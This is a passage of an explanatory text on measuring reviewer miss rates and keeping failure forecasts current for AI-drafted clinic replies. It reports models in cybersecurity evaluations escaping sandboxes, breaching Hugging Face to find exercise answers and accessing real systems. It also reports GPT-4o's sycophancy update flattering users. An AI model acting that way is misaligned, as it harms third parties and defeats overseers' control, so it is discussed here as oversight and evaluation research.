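A published miss rate comes from different reviewers doing different work, so the clinics need to measure their own. They can't calculate it from their ordinary records. In a month, clinicians flag 4,056 drafts, and a senior colleague who reads them all confirms that 60 are dangerous. Nobody rechecks the other 195,944. The clinics would see the same 60 catches if the system had written 67 dangerous drafts and clinicians had missed about 10% of them, or if it had written 600 and clinicians had missed 90%.

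Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. If only patients who test positive go on to the definitive examination, nearly all known cases will be ones the test caught, and the test will seem to miss hardly anyone. Complaints reveal only some of the missed cases. Suppose patients and pharmacists report 5 of the month's 140 escaped drafts. The records then contain 65 dangerous drafts, of which clinicians missed 5, so the miss rate appears to be 8% instead of 70%. A network that collected complaints more thoroughly would appear to have worse reviewers.

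To find the real rate, somebody has to put known errors in front of the clinicians or read again what they approved.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known error planted in review work to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the clinics put a wrong dose into 60 of 600 drafts in one week, and software withdraws each planted draft once the clinician has decided. Clinicians approve 18 of the 60, a miss rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. With 600 seeded errors and 180 misses, the interval would be about 26% to 34%. Ten times as many seeded errors make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number.

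These intervals assume that the results are independent, which they may not be if a few people do all the reviewing. If six clinicians each see ten seeds and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 60 seeds provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 17% and 47%. Spreading the seeds over more clinicians takes little extra effort and avoids most of this widening.

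Because the seeds measured the wrong thing, using six hundred of them would only have produced a narrow interval around 30%, less than half the true overall miss rate. The clinics' true miss rates are 50% for wrong doses and 90% for overlooked emergencies. The trial's estimate was too low because it left out overlooked emergencies, which are harder to catch, and because clinicians checked doses more carefully during a week when one draft in ten had a wrong dose.

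### Threat Image Projection

Many airports test screeners during routine work with Threat Image Projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In another version, the screener sees a stored image of a whole bag containing a threat, which works only where the screener cannot see the real bag. The system records whether the screener responds and then reveals the planted image.

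*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in UK law in January 2023, has design rules that would also suit the clinics. Operators must be able to set the share of planted images. Nothing may warn the screener that one is coming, and a screener should not see the same stored bag image again within 12 months. The system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months.

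TIP's feedback rules are also sensible because they avoid the constant feedback that Caruso and colleagues linked to a larger low-prevalence effect. The screener gets a message after catching or missing a planted threat, and after flagging a bag that had none, but not after correctly passing a bag.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threat images. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. Screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed loose items in a tray but only 8% of those that showed a bag.

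Unrealistic images should be easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores probably overstate detection of real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, all their misses would be among the other two thirds, and the miss rate there would be 18% instead of 12%. The miss rate for a skillfully hidden bomb could be even higher. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners, since those who score well also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

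The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a similar problem in tests where role players try to carry forbidden items through airport checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that screeners had recognised the local testers. Staff at seven of the ten airports contacted for the audit said they had trouble finding testers whom screeners wouldn't recognise. The government keeps the scores secret, so the size of the gap is not public.

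Clinicians could also recognize the clinics' seeds, for example if whoever plants them writes "milligrams" where the system writes "mg". After a trial, the managers could show clinicians a mix of planted and genuine dangerous drafts and ask which were planted. If the clinicians guess better than chance, the measured miss rate is probably too low.

TIP detection rates are also hard to compare over time. US officials told GAO that they might replace images that screeners nearly always catch with harder ones, and reassess images that screeners often miss. This is reasonable for training, but it means that average detection can change because the images changed. To compare one year with the next, the clinics need to keep part of the set unchanged and show it to clinicians who have not seen it.

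### Becker's experiments with planted targets

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how planted targets affect people's detection of real ones. In the first of four experiments, 102 students searched for a T among L shapes. Each did a normal block of 250 searches, 10% of which contained a T, and a second block with 50 extra searches. For about half the students, the extra searches were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the rest, the extra searches came together in the middle and half contained a T. Students saw the correct answer after each extra search but not after the others.

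Both versions raised detection in the real searches, and students still hardly ever reported a T that was not there. In the next experiment, the researchers tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. They had 160 students search for either a T or an O and varied how often each letter appeared in the extras. The more often they planted a letter, the more the students improved at finding it. When they planted only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other.

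The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other made up 20%. Detection rose from 68% without planted targets to 76% with them. In both conditions, students inspected about 17 of the 24 items before giving up, so they did not search more thoroughly when targets were planted. However, they looked earlier at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter.

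In the fourth experiment, only about half of the 81 students got feedback on the planted targets. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Feedback made no clear difference to the improvement, so Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making a target seem more common. Consistent with this, planting raised the share of searches containing the frequently planted letter from 10% to 27.5%, but raised the other letter's share only to 12.5%.

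They still recommend feedback, because students who got it found more targets overall. But the advantage was not clearly larger in the block where students received the feedback, so part of it may come from other differences between the two groups.

Finding a T among Ls is very different from finding a wrong dose in a paragraph, and Becker and colleagues say it remains open how far the benefit extends to varied, realistic targets. If reading works the same way, planting wrong doses teaches clinicians to look at doses. In the clinics' trial, misses of wrong doses fell from 50% to 30%, while misses of emergencies stayed at 90%. With 100 dangerous drafts of each kind a month, 120 would get past review at those rates. A manager who applied the measured 30% to all 200 would forecast only 60. Once the seeding stopped, the number getting past review would return to 140.

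### Keeping seeds from changing the result

Seeding changes the miss rate it is meant to measure, as Epping and colleagues found with blood cells. The change benefits patients but complicates the estimate. One solution is to keep seeding permanently, so that the miss rate measured with seeds is the rate of the actual review process and needs no correction.

If the clinics want to know the miss rate without seeds, they should keep seeds rare. One seed per 1,000 drafts would roughly double the frequency of dangerous drafts, from 0.1% to 0.2%, whereas the trial raised it to 10%. At 200,000 drafts a month, they would still collect 60 seeds in nine days and 600 in three months. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, people's criterion shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that slope held, going from 0.1% to 10% would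 shift the criterion by about half a standard deviation, and going to 0.2% would hardly shift it. But few of the experiments tested prevalences below 1%, and reviewers may respond to a doubling even when both rates are tiny.

Rare planted errors can measure the miss rate of the whole network, but not of each clinician. If 100 clinicians share the work, each sees two planted errors a month and would need two and a half years to see 60. Managers who want individual scores will be tempted to plant more, but the scores will then measure how clinicians perform when they expect errors.

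The clinics could also measure the effect of seeding by randomly assigning clinicians to different seeding rates. If clinicians miss 68% of seeds at one per 1,000 drafts, 55% at one per 100 and 30% at one per ten, the miss rate without seeds is probably close to 70%. Another check is the false alarm rate, which the clinics already record. If clinicians flag far more sound drafts in weeks with seeds, they have probably lowered their criterion for flagging. A steady false alarm rate is less informative, because Becker's students caught more targets without raising more false alarms.

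The seeds should cover every important failure mode, with a separate result for each. Past dangerous drafts make more realistic seeds than invented ones, but the sample is skewed because of verification bias, again. Most of the dangerous drafts the clinics know about were caught by a clinician, so they are easier to catch than average. Drafts that came to light through a complaint or a second reading make better seeds.

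Whoever plants the errors must also make sure that none reaches a patient. If the software fails to withdraw one planted draft in 1,000, it will eventually send a planted overdose to a patient. Using invented patients with invented records removes that danger, although a clinician at a small practice might notice an unfamiliar name.

### Reading approved drafts again

The clinics can avoid planting anything by having other clinicians read a random sample of the approved drafts. If $P$ is the number of approved drafts, $n$ the size of the sample, $k$ the number of dangerous drafts in it and $C$ the number that the original reviewers caught, then the estimated number missed and the estimated miss rate are

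$$\hat{M} = \frac{P\,k}{n}, \qquad \hat{m} = \frac{\hat{M}}{\hat{M} + C}$$

If a second reading of 14,000 drafts finds ten dangerous ones, the estimated number missed is 195,944 × 10 / 14,000, or about 140. The review caught 60, so its estimated miss rate is 140 / 200, or 70%.

The miss rate is hard to measure because only about one approved draft in 1,400 is dangerous, so the sample has to be large. The table shows typical results, with approximate intervals that treat the 60 catches as exact.

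| Drafts read again | Hours at a minute each | Dangerous drafts found | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 2 | 69% | 21% to 89% |
| 14,000 | 233 | 10 | 70% | 53% to 81% |
| 56,000 | 933 | 40 | 70% | 62% to 76% |

About one in eight samples of 3,000 drafts would contain no dangerous drafts, giving an estimated miss rate of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 77%. For other review processes, the analyst can estimate how many approved items to read by dividing the number of failures they want to find by the share of approved items that are failures. Finding 100 failures lets the analyst estimate the number missed to within about 20%, but for the clinics that means reading 140,000 drafts.

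An automated grader can make the search much faster. Suppose the grader from the earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound ones, does equally well on the approved drafts. It flags 1,091 of them, which clinicians read in about 18 hours, finding 112 dangerous ones. Adding the 60 already caught gives a miss rate of at least 112/172, or 65%. To estimate how many dangerous drafts the grader missed, the clinics would still need to review a random sample of the drafts it did not flag.

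The formula also assumes that the second reading catches every dangerous draft. If the second clinicians missed 70% too, they would find about three of the ten dangerous drafts in the 14,000, and the estimated miss rate would be 41%. The second clinicians should therefore have more time than the first reviewers and check each draft against the full record.

The second readers also should not know that a colleague has approved the drafts. Approved drafts contain even fewer failures than the ordinary queue, so a reader who knows they were approved has good reason to expect none. Managers can hide the earlier approval by mixing in some drafts known to be dangerous, which also lets them estimate the second readers' own miss rate. As with any seeds, the managers have to keep these few enough not to change how people read.

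### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If two clinicians read every draft and either can stop it, a dangerous draft escapes only when both miss it. Suppose a clinic has improved its review so that each clinician misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses have a correlation $\rho$ and each has a miss rate $m$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

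If two clinicians each miss 30% of dangerous drafts and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of them, or 18 out of 200. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both will miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 17%, which is 35 out of 200. The second clinician still misses 30% of all dangerous drafts, but 58% of those that the first has missed.

Two clinicians' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each clinician misses 1% of the easy ones and 59% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. Almost none of the easy errors and 35% of the hard ones get past both clinicians, which averages 17%, the same as with a correlation of 0.4.

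An error that is hard for one clinician to catch is often hard for the next, for the same reasons. Both may see the same wrong weight in the record, or an approval screen that omits the patient's later message. Both may have learned to worry about the same symptoms. Epping and colleagues add that people who see the same low share of positive cases develop the same bias towards a negative answer. A pharmacist working from dispensing records may therefore catch more of the errors the first clinician missed than a second clinician with the same screen would, even if the pharmacist is no better overall.

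To estimate the correlation, the clinics could have pairs of clinicians separately read the same 60 seeds. If each clinician misses 18, they should share about five misses if their errors are independent and about ten if the correlation is 0.4. Without seeds, the clinics could apply capture-recapture to the dangerous drafts that each clinician catches, but shared blind spots would again make the estimated miss rate too low. Suppose two clinicians each catch 140 of 200 dangerous drafts, including 115 that both catch. The formula gives an estimated total of 140 × 140 / 115, or about 170 dangerous drafts, which implies that each clinician misses 18% instead of 30%.

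### Starting from someone else's rate

When an analyst cannot measure the miss rate yet, for instance because the clinicians have not started using the system, they can start with a published rate for similar work or with a human reliability table. Engineers developed these tables to estimate how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear power plants.

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttman published in 1983. An analyst divides a job into steps and looks up an error probability for each. These values come partly from data on control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical plants, and partly from expert judgment. The analyst raises them for stress or inexperience, allows for dependence between steps, and adds up the probabilities of the ways the job can fail. For someone checking another person's routine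 work, THERP gives a miss rate of 10% with written materials and 20% without, each uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

THERP also accounts for shared failures, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete. For two checkers with equal miss rates, its low, moderate and high levels are the same as correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5 in the formula above. If two clinicians each miss 30%, their joint miss rate is 12% at the moderate level and about 20% at the high level. The analyst chooses the level by judgment, and assuming too little dependence can make a second reviewer look much more valuable than they are.

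The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a British method from the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst chooses a general type of task and multiplies its error rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. A fairly simple task that people do quickly or with little attention has an error rate of 9%. Shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst thinks a fifth of that effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × (11 − 1) = 3 and the estimate is 27%. A colleague who thinks half of it applies gets a multiplier of 6 and an estimate of 54%.

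When local data arrive, Bayesian updating combines them with the starting estimate. A simple way to do this is to treat the starting estimate as an imaginary earlier trial with $a$ misses and $b$ catches. After $x$ misses in $n$ real seeds, the new estimate is

$$\frac{a + x}{a + b + n}$$

Statisticians call this updating a beta distribution. The size of the imaginary trial expresses how much the analyst trusts the borrowed rate.

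Suppose the clinics run a better trial, in which seeds are rare and have the right mix of failure modes. Clinicians miss 13 of the first 20 seeds and 43 of the first 60. Before the trial, the managers might have estimated the miss rate at 20%, the figure from THERP, or at 70%, which is in the middle of the range for physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages.

| Starting estimate | Imaginary trial | After 20 seeds | After 60 seeds |
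|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, from THERP | 2 misses in 10 | 50% | 64% |
| 70%, from the physicians | 7 misses in 10 | 67% | 71% |
| 20%, from THERP, with more confidence | 20 misses in 100 | 28% | 39% |

After 60 seeds, the first two starting points lead to similar estimates, with 95% ranges of about 53% to 75% and 60% to 81%. In the last row, managers put too much trust in a poor match, so their estimate is still 39% after 60 seeds, even though clinicians missed most of them.

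There are good reasons to give a control-room rate less weight than that. A control-room operator works with gauges, alarms and written procedures and often knows exactly which reading would be wrong, whereas a clinician looks for an unspecified error in fluent prose. Neither THERP nor HEART directly adjusts for how rarely errors occur, which alone can greatly change the miss rate.

Borrowed rates can also be too pessimistic. A typical THERP error rate for routine, repetitive operations is 0.3% to 1% per operation. A pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453 makes 3,996 critical keystrokes, so those rates predict 12 to 40 wrong notes per performance.

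A newer collection from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, includes data from published experiments and from work outside the nuclear industry, so analysts are more likely to find a similar task. For the clinics, the study of physicians is still the closer match. If the clinics had started from THERP, they would have forecast 40 escapes a month instead of 140, but the first 20 seeds would have been enough to show that the forecast was badly wrong.

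## What makes an earlier analysis go out of date

Suppose the clinics have a good list of failure modes, a failure rate from a faithful replay, a tested grader and a miss rate from rare seeded errors, and they forecast that 140 dangerous replies a month will reach patients. The forecast also depends on the fifth premise, that nothing relevant has changed since they took those measurements. Something usually has, but most changes make only some of the measurements out of date, and the clinics can keep the rest.

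### Four kinds of change

The requests can change even when the system and the clinicians stay the same. In winter, for example, more patients write about coughs and fevers.

What counts as a failure can change. If new medical guidance lowered the maximum dose of a painkiller for people who weigh under 50 kg, some drafts that clinicians had correctly labelled as sound would then count as dangerous.

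The system's model, instructions, tools or surrounding software can change without the buyer knowing, because suppliers control some of these parts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one system of cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A buyer who tested only the model would not find this failure.

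An earlier analysis can go out of date when the reviewers are replaced, or when they get a new screen or more work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the workload grew for the people who check the tasks used to train its models, and that by spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say that overwork caused those dismissals, but a miss rate measured in a quieter year would have been a poor guide to what reviewers were missing by then.

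| What changed | What the clinics can keep | What they must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Failure rates for each type of message, and miss rates for each failure mode if workload and the rarity of failures are similar | The mix of messages, and failure rates for any new type |
| What counts as a failure | The saved messages and drafts | The labels, and so every rate that depends on them, including the grader's and the clinicians' |
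| System | The saved messages and the definition of failure | Failure rates, the grader's error rates and the clinicians' miss rates on the new system's errors |
| Reviewers | Failure rates and the grader's error rates | The clinicians' miss and false alarm rates |

A change in the definition often takes the least work to deal with, because clinicians can relabel old drafts without running the system again. A change to the system takes the most. The new system's errors may be harder to notice, as Edakoth and colleagues found with face recognition algorithms, so even the clinicians' old miss rate is only a starting estimate.

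If clinicians catch 90 dangerous drafts in a month instead of the usual 60, any of the four changes could be the reason. To find out which, the managers can vary one thing and hold the others fixed. They can test the system by running last quarter's messages through today's version, with the old definition and the same labellers. They can test the definition by relabelling last quarter's drafts under the new one. They can test the reviewers by giving today's clinicians the old seeded errors, if they have not seen them before. If none of these tests explains the rise, the messages have probably changed.

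### Correcting for a changed mix of requests

When only the mix has changed, the clinics can often correct the old failure rate by arithmetic. If $r_k$ is the failure rate for messages of type $k$ and $q_k$ is that type's new share of all messages, the new overall rate is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \sum_k q_k r_k$$

Suppose wrong doses occur only in replies to questions about medicines, and overlooked emergencies occur only in replies to messages about new symptoms. The clinics still receive 200,000 messages a month.

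| Type of message | Share in autumn | Share in winter | Failure rate | Dangerous drafts in autumn | Dangerous drafts in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 20% | 20% | 0.25% | 100 | 100 |
| New symptoms | 25% | 40% | 0.20% | 100 | 160 |
| Appointments and other administration | 55% | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.10%, then 0.13% | 200 | 260 |

Clinicians miss half of the wrong doses and 90% of the overlooked emergencies, so 194 dangerous replies (50 with wrong doses and 144 with overlooked emergencies) would reach patients in a winter month instead of 140. The clinics can calculate this without generating new drafts.

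The same calculation can be done by weighting individual drafts, as in importance sampling. Each draft's weight is the new share of its type divided by the old share, so a draft about new symptoms counts as 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 drafts. Weighting doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the measured failure rates, though. If the 0.20% came from ten failures in 5,000 drafts, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 0.10% to 0.37%, and the winter figure of 160 could be anywhere from about 77 to 294.

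Reweighting also assumes that messages within each type are as risky as before. If more of the winter messages about symptoms come from patients who are short of breath, the failure rate for that type may rise, and the clinics would have to split the type into narrower ones.

If the clinics have never received a type of message, such as photographs of rashes, its old share is zero and its weight is undefined. Photographs could come to make up 5% of messages, or 10,000 a month. The system would then produce 10 more dangerous drafts a month if it failed on 0.1% of them, and 500 more if it failed on 5%. The old sample has no evidence about which rate is more likely, so the clinics would have to test photographs separately.

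### One sepsis model at many hospitals

This problem arose in hospitals before it arose with language models. Epic, a supplier of medical record software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested its second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems.

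The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, so the model put about 8% to 18% of such pairs in the wrong order. A hospital could not have known from another health system's result where in that range its own would fall.

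Reweighting for sepsis prevalence would not remove that difference, because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. The patients must have differed in other ways, or staff must have recorded or diagnosed sepsis differently.

The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common the condition is, as with the graders' flags. If a model issues warnings for 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without it, 43% of its warnings are correct in a hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis, but only 20% are correct where 2% do.

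The first version did far worse in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* concludes that it did not achieve meaningful sensitivity, and that random alerts would have had similar specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who get no warning). The version, setting and methods all differ from those in the four-system study, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of location alone. The warnings were also live during the study, so the results may partly reflect how staff responded to them. Clinicians may have ordered antibiotics and tests because of a warning, and those orders may have changed the model's scores.

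Changing the unit of counting can affect a model's measured performance as much as changing the hospital. For the same patients and model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The share of warnings that were correct fell from 14.5% by stay (about six false warnings for every true one) to about 4% by prediction (24 false for every true one). The prediction-level figure is more useful to a nurse who has to respond to each warning.

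Covid-19 then changed the mix of patients at hospitals that were already using the model. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the change in patients could have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Only the first explanation would be a fault in the model, and counting alerts cannot distinguish between the two.

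### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

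OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good test and trial results more weight than the impressions of a few testers, and released the new version.

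A larger trial would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery, and a measure based on whether they like the replies partly rewards the failure. Adding users would have measured approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results for the separate changes therefore did not carry over to the combination. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy it could still miss the problem.

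OpenAI says that people had also started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Excessive praise for a poem is a nuisance, but agreeing with somebody who wants to stop taking their medication could be dangerous. A low severity score for sycophancy might have been right in 2024 but wrong by April 2025, even if the model had stayed the same. The missing test was mainly a failure of the first premise, that the list of failure modes is complete enough, but the change in use made the omission more serious.

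OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative. That rule could be hard to apply because testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI does not report how often testers' concerns have been wrong in the past.

### Tests that were not isolated

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models in such exercises had reached real systems.

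Anthropic assumed that its models had no internet access and told them so, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose environments it was using. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, all involving Irregular. A misconfiguration at Irregular also gave OpenAI's models internet access they had been told they did not have.

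In the first incident OpenAI (2026) disclosed, the company had assumed that models could use the network only to install software through an internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their exercise.

Anthropic's assumption was false from the start, and checking the connection before the runs would have shown it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested its sandbox, but the models still got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Passing such a test shows that a sandbox can hold the models and human attackers that have tried it. A more capable model changes the system, so it can make the result out of date even if the sandbox stays the same.

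Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about 4 per 100,000, which would be a poor base rate for a released product because the models believed they were in a simulation and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured the effect of such conditions and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the exercise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A failure rate therefore describes a whole system, and a buyer who changes the instructions can't assume that the model's published rate still applies.

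Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks evaluators to tell models not to use the internet, rather than tell models they have no access, because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. OpenAI has added more layers of isolation, and it monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

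Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Cutting off internet access during testing prevents such harm but makes the test less like ordinary use, so the measured rates may apply to it less well.

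### A better model with the same reviewers

Improving the model can make its reviewers less effective, because people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. For example, reviewers who missed 10% of failures when the model failed 5% of the time might miss 30% when a new model fails 0.5% of the time.

| Per 100,000 uses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 500 |
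| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Escaped failures | 500 | 150 |

The model fails a tenth as often, but escaped failures fall only by a factor of 3.3. An analyst who kept the old miss rate would forecast 50 of them, a third of the true number. In general, if the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new values,

$$\frac{E_1}{E_0} = \frac{N_1}{N_0} \times \frac{f_1}{f_0} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $E$ is the number of escaped failures, $N$ the number of uses, $f$ the failure rate and $m$ the miss rate.

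If the number of uses stays the same, more failures escape when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If the failure rate only halves, to 2.5%, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 25%, then 625 failures escape instead of 500. But a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 10% can grow at most tenfold, and fewer failures must escape if the new model fails less than a tenth as often as the old one. At the clinics, where clinicians already miss 70% of failures, fewer will escape with any model that fails less than 70% as often.

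The rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% is an illustration, and rarity alone might raise it less. In the laboratory experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion (the level of suspicion at which a person reports something) moved by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of prevalence. A shift of that size would raise the miss rate only to about 15%, and escaped failures would fall sevenfold. However, few of those experiments tested prevalence below 1%, where the effect per percentage point could be much larger.

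A reviewer who weighs misses against false alarms consistently would respond more strongly. Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity is 2, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a share $\pi$ of drafts are failures, this reviewer flags a draft when the level of suspicion it raises is at least $(1-\pi)/(20\pi)$ times as likely for a failure as for a sound draft. With the bell curves used earlier for the clinicians, that rule gives these results.

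| Failure rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Escaped failures per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% | 42% | 71 |
| 10% | 8% | 27% | 81 |
| 5% | 15% | 17% | 76 |
| 0.5% | 56% | 1.6% | 28 |

When the failure rate falls from 20% to 5%, slightly more failures escape, because the reviewer no longer flags almost half of the sound drafts. This is still an improvement by the reviewer's own weights, since having fewer false alarms outweighs the extra misses, though the people who receive the extra bad replies might disagree. When the rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, escaped failures fall by a factor of 2.7, close to the factor in the first example.

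The number of failures that escape review can also rise even if people review the same way, if the new model makes fewer easy-to-catch errors and more hard-to-catch ones. If the clinics' new model made no dosing errors but missed 180 emergencies a month, it would fail 10% less often than the old one, but 162 failures would escape review instead of 140.

Managers may also respond to a better model. They might give each clinician more drafts, or let half the drafts go out unread, which would raise the miss rate from 70% to 85%. They might also use the system more. In the example with the threefold fall, quadrupling use would raise escaped failures from 500 to 600.

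### Whether any analysis can last

A failure analysis can go out of date before it is finished if the model is updated often. In about a year to May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. If the clinics' supplier updated its model at that pace, an analysis that took three months would describe a model that patients no longer encountered.

This is a good argument against treating the analysis as a single result with a single date. The collection of messages and the definition of a dangerous draft can outlast several models, and much of the work goes into those. The clinics can also state the conditions under which their forecast holds. They might say that the figure of 140 applies to

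- one named version of the model, with its present instructions and tools,
- text messages from patients, of which 20% to 30% describe new symptoms,
- the definition of a dangerous draft adopted in March, and
- clinicians who read no more than 40 drafts an hour.

The range for symptoms comes from the reweighting formula. If the share of messages about medicines stays the same, 122 dangerous replies a month would escape at a symptom share of 20% and 158 at 30%, which the managers might accept as close enough to 140. At the winter share of 40%, anyone can see that the forecast no longer applies without waiting for complaints. The conditions have to be checkable. With a condition like "while use remains similar", the clinics would not know when to stop relying on the number or start a new analysis.

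Developers have begun to adopt similar rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

Stated conditions work only for changes that somebody thought to include. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) aims for structured, evidence-based safety arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes such rigour difficult. In the sandbox escape, for example, the relevant condition was that no model could find an unknown flaw in the software service, and nobody could have confirmed that in advance. The clinics can check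 their conditions more easily, by looking up the model's version, counting the types of message and seeing how many drafts each clinician reads.

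## Designing a failure analysis to be repeated

The clinics' forecast of 140 escaped failures a month holds only under stated conditions, and eventually one of them will no longer hold. The managers will then have to repeat the analysis, and to learn whether the system has become safer, they will need to measure the same things in the same way. But an exact repeat would test the new system on old messages for old failures, so they have to decide during the first round what to keep fixed and what to renew.

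### An anchor set and a fresh sample

| Part of the analysis | Kept fixed | Renewed each round |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The definition of a dangerous draft, counted per reply | Newly discovered failure modes |
| Messages | An anchor set of 1,000 saved messages, each with the patient's record as it then stood | A random sample of last month's messages |
| Labels | The grader, its instructions and a set of drafts with clinicians' labels | Labelled drafts from the current system |
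| Reviewers | A reserve of seeded errors for clinicians who have not seen them | Fresh seeded errors, modelled on the current system's mistakes |
| Forecasts | The scoring rule and the period for checking | The forecasts themselves |

The clinics run every version of the system on an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of cases. A random 1,000 messages would produce about one dangerous draft, so the clinics choose kinds of message that have caused trouble, such as long lists of symptoms. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of the set's 1,000 messages and the new one on 35. If the models had answered two different sets of 1,000 messages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

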